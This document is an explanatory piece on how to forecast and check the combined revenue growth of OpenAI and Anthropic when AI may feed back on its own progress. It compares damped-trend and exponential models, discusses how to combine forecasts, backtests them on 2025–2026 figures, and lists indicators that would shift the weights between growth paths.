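The calculation doesn't show when growth will slow or which link will fail. Revenue could triple three more times and still be under 3 per cent of the world economy, or it could level off next year. The calculation also doesn't set a limit on what AI can do, since models can keep improving while competition holds down prices.

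## How should a forecast be made and checked when feedback is suspected?

No forecaster can yet tell which link in the AI feedback loop will weaken, or when. It therefore makes sense to keep several models of growth in use and to decide in advance what evidence would favour each. A forecaster can do this in six steps:

1. Choose the quantity to forecast and the scale for measuring its growth.
2. Fit rival models in which growth levels off, stays steady or feeds on itself.
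3. Give each model a weight.
4. State the forecast as a distribution, meaning a range of outcomes with probabilities.
5. Backtest the method from several past dates.
6. Write down which future observations would change the weights.

### The quantity and its scale

The combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a good quantity to forecast, because it hardly changes when customers switch between the two. You and Bye put it at $105 billion in August 2026. But Axios (2026) reported an estimate of about $120 billion in late July, which is 14 per cent higher. An error in the starting figure carries over in full to the forecast, as it did in Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2025. A forecaster should therefore record the source of the starting figure and use the same source to check the result.

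The choice of scale can matter even more. Combined revenue had risen from $30 billion at the start of 2026. If it kept adding dollars at the same pace for three more years, it would reach about $470 billion, but if it kept multiplying at the same pace (7.5× a year, by You and Bye's calculation), it would reach $44 trillion, or around 40 per cent of today's world economy. A logarithmic scale suits growth that builds on itself, but a straight line on that scale is a very strong assumption. For benchmark scores, log-odds are usually the better choice.

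### Rival models

The rising-ceiling equation can produce all three kinds of growth, depending on b, the elasticity of the ceiling with respect to use. Since b is hard to estimate from early data, the forecaster needs outside evidence, such as price elasticities and learning rates. A more elaborate fit can't replace this evidence because, as Lafond and colleagues note, fitting more than one parameter to a short series often makes forecasts worse.

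It also helps to forecast each link separately, as simulation models do. If computing power grows as predicted but revenue doesn't, the forecaster knows which part of the model to change.

### Damped trends

Business forecasters have a well-tested rule for growth that fades, the damped trend:

forecast for h periods ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × current trend

The damping parameter φ is normally between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.6, growth is 60 per cent of the current trend in the next period, 36 per cent in the second and 22 per cent in the third. However far ahead the forecast goes, total growth never exceeds φ/(1 − φ) times the trend, which is 1.5 times here. If φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged.

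Much of the evidence comes from competitions run by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, in which forecasting methods are tested on the hidden final part of many data series. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on the 1,001 series from one of the first of these competitions. The table gives average percentage errors.

| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight-line trend |
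|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |

The median error, averaged over all horizons, fell only from 8.8 to 8.4 per cent, so damping helped mainly by preventing some very large overshoots. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, calls the damped trend the most accurate single extrapolation method on average. He also cites Steven Schnaars, who reviewed 30 years of published forecasts for new technologies and markets. Most were too high, and those that assumed accelerating growth had the largest errors.

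But damping the trend barely improved accuracy on yearly series, most of which had strong trends. Another system that damped every series had the best median error in the competition but a poor average error, because it made a few extremely large errors. Its long-range forecasts were far too low on strongly trending series.

A rule can lower the average error and still fail badly for the technologies that matter here. Suppose that growth fades for 95 products out of 100, and that damping cuts the forecast error for those from 20 to 15 per cent. For the other five, which have strong feedback, it raises the error from 20 to 80 per cent. The average error still falls, from 20 to about 18 per cent. Most series in the competition data do seem to have weak or erratic trends. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the method to 3,003 series from a later competition,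 and the best fit included damping in 70 or 84 per cent of them, depending on how they set the starting values.

The usual limit on φ also rules out acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, φ = 1 gives steady exponential growth, and the growth rate can rise only if φ is above 1. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie considered such values probably too dangerous for an automatic method. Excluding them is sensible for a warehouse with thousands of spare parts to forecast, but accelerating growth is the possibility that a forecaster of AI most needs to consider.

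Gardner accepts that the damped trend method may forecast too little growth when trends are strong. He would let the data determine φ, and he rejects the rule that trends should fade whenever the forecast extends further than the history behind it, because he considers it too cautious. But a few years of AI revenue are not enough to estimate φ well. The damped trend is best used as one of the rival models, with substantial weight because of its record.

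### Weighting and combining

Weighting models only by how well they fit past data can mislead. Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in July 2025, with a standard statistical test favouring the slowdown over steady growth by 7 to 1. A forecaster who began with even odds and took that ratio at face value would have given the slowdown an 88 per cent chance, but growth sped up instead.

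The exact weights in a combined forecast matter less than one might expect. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 50 years of research and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 contest, one equal-weight average came third on yearly series, and *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of several methods.

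When forecasts are combined, weights estimated from past accuracy often do worse than equal weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives the usual explanation, which is that estimating the weights introduces errors that can exceed the benefit if the best weights are nearly equal. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

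Averaging helps most when forecasts err in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues observe that this rarely happens, because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, also stress diversity among forecasts. Combining a curve fitted to revenue figures with an estimate based on planned computing capacity and a survey of customers' budgets would probably help more than combining three curves fitted to the same revenue figures.

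### Three years from $105 billion

You and Bye describe a natural expectation that AI companies' growth will slow from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50 per cent, then to 20–30 per cent. The table compares that path, in billions of dollars, with continued tripling.

| Path | August 2026 | August 2027 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (×2, ×1.5, ×1.25) | 105 | 210 | 315 | 394 |
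| Tripling each year | 105 | 315 | 945 | 2,835 |

The slowing path is close to a damped trend. If revenue growth started at tripling and φ were 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, revenue would then multiply by 1.93, 1.49 and 1.27. The tripling path includes no acceleration and is slower than the companies' actual growth in 2025.

Suppose the forecaster gives the slowing path a weight of 70 per cent and tripling 30 per cent. There are several ways to reduce this to one number:

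| Summary for August 2029 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.7 × 394 + 0.3 × 2,835 | $1,126 billion |
| Geometric mean | 394^0.7 × 2,835^0.3 | $712 billion |
| Likelier path | | $394 billion |

The arithmetic mean suits an investor whose gains are proportional to revenue and who holds many such bets. The geometric mean is the average on a logarithmic scale. Neither mean is close to the revenue forecast on either path. A company that built capacity for $1,126 billion would have almost three times what it needed on the slowing path and 40 per cent of what it needed if revenue kept tripling. Revenue on the more likely path is a better single guess, but reporting it alone leaves out a 30 per cent chance of revenue seven times as high.

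A distribution avoids the problem. Suppose actual revenue typically ends up within a factor of 1.5 of whichever path is right (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Revenue in August 2029 then has an 80 per cent chance of being between about $255 billion and $3.4 trillion, and a 31 per cent chance of exceeding $1 trillion. It has only about an 8 per cent chance of being between $700 billion and $1.6 trillion, a wide band around the arithmetic mean.

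Even that distribution may be too narrow, since several forecasts of AI revenue about a year ahead missed by almost a factor of two. People tend to make their ranges too narrow. For example, some of Carlini's readers were 90 per cent sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, but investors have since valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

### Testing on past dates

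Lafond and colleagues backtest by fitting a model to a short window of data, usually six years, and forecasting every later year on record. They then move the window forward a year and repeat. Because the windows overlap, the errors for a single technology aren't independent, and many forecasts may be equivalent to only a few separate tests.

The revenue history of OpenAI and Anthropic allows a very small backtest. The table shows forecasts made from three past dates by extending the most recent growth rate then available, first unchanged and then damped with φ = 0.6.

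| Forecast | Recent growth, per year | Steady exponential | Damped trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of 2025 to the start of 2026 | 3.1× | $20 billion | $13 billion | $30 billion |
| From the start of 2026 to the end of July | 4.7× | $74 billion | $52 billion | $105 billion |
| From the end of July 2026 to the end of October | 7.5× | $174 billion | $142 billion | $131 billion |

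The steady exponential did better on the first two dates and the damped trend on the third. Averaging them would not have helped much, because both were too low on the first two dates and too high on the third. Three tests on the same two companies can't show which rule is better, but five of the six forecasts missed by about 30 per cent or more.

A backtest of a feedback model has to forecast every link in the loop, which the backtests of Wright's law did not do.

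### Observations that would shift the weights

It takes a long time to tell the two paths apart from revenue. By the end of October 2026, the slowing path implied a combined run rate of about $125 billion and the tripling path $138 billion. The actual figure was about $131 billion, midway between them, so the weights should stay at 70 and 30 per cent. Even a figure closer to one path would have been weak evidence, because the two estimates of the starting figure differ by more than the two paths do.

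By August 2027 the paths will be $105 billion apart. If actual revenue typically falls within a factor of 1.2 of the right path, the forecaster can calculate the new weights in advance:

| Combined run rate in August 2027 | New weight on tripling |
|---|---|
| $220 billion | 6% |
| $257 billion | 30% |
| $300 billion | 74% |

Writing this table down makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The new weight on tripling may still be too high for a three-year forecast, because revenue could triple once more and then slow.

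Four other indicators could separate the models sooner:

| Indicator | If growth is levelling off | If feedback is strong | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth by product generation | Each new model raises total revenue by a smaller percentage | Each new model raises it by as large a percentage or more | Partly |
| Spending by older customers | Flattens out | Rises again with each better model | One overall figure for Anthropic |
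| Revenue per unit of compute | Falls as capacity grows | Holds steady or rises | Only roughly |
| Research output with staff and compute held fixed | Flat or falling | Rises with each better model | No |

Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. This share is less striking given how fast revenue grew. Revenue in the third quarter was 3.6 times that in the first, so new models would have brought in 72 per cent of third-quarter revenue even if customers had kept spending as much as before on old ones.

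The change in total revenue after a launch is more informative. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's run rate rose 35 per cent in the first weeks of the third quarter, when it launched GPT-5.6. But a launch can take customers from a rival. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the same quarter to a period when its models compared less well with others. The forecaster should therefore look at the companies' combined revenue after each launch.

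Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 per cent means that existing customers were spending far more than a year earlier. However, Sacra reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few companies may have had a large effect on the retention figure. Breaking down spending by the year customers joined would show whether it levels off over time.

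Revenue per unit of compute can be approximated by comparing revenue with compute costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, does this for Anthropic by quarter and finds that revenue has pulled ahead. Costs are an imperfect measure of compute because they also rise when its price does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's return to a loss in the third quarter to capacity bought at short notice. OpenAI publishes its capacity in gigawatts, which avoids the price problem. Its revenue per gigawatt was about $6 billion in 2024 and $7 billion in 2025, so it showed no sign of decline by then.

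The most valuable indicator would be research output with inputs such as staff and computing power held fixed, but no laboratory publishes it. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest, but the company's staff and computing power were growing at the time. A laboratory could estimate this output by giving two similar teams the same computing budget and letting only one use the newest model.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

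Once investors act on a forecast, it becomes part of the feedback loop. If they expect high revenue, they pay for data centres and research, which makes high revenue more likely. Lafond and colleagues cite a similar argument about experience curves: as a firm produces more, it expects to produce more in future, so it has more reason to invest in research that lowers costs. Some of the fall in costs that seems to come from production experience may therefore come from research prompted by forecasts.

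Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power rest on such a forecast, and Azhar remarks that its filing doesn't show whether the company can grow fast enough to pay for them. If it can't, the forecasts that strengthened the loop will later weaken it by leaving the company with bills it can't pay.

Low forecasts can also come true by limiting supply. Suppose customers would spend $300 billion next year, but a company forecasts $200 billion and builds only enough capacity for that. Revenue will be about $200 billion, and the forecast will look accurate. If the company had forecast $400 billion and built for it, revenue would have been $300 billion and the error would have been obvious. Records from a period of shortage can therefore make low forecasts look better than they were. Buying capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did, reduces this effect but costs more.

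Forecasters should also avoid counting the same belief twice. If companies order data centres because they expect revenue to triple, those orders are not independent evidence that it will. The orders do show that the capacity may exist, so it helps to state how much investment each path assumes. If revenue then falls short, the forecaster can check whether demand was lower than expected or the capacity was never built.
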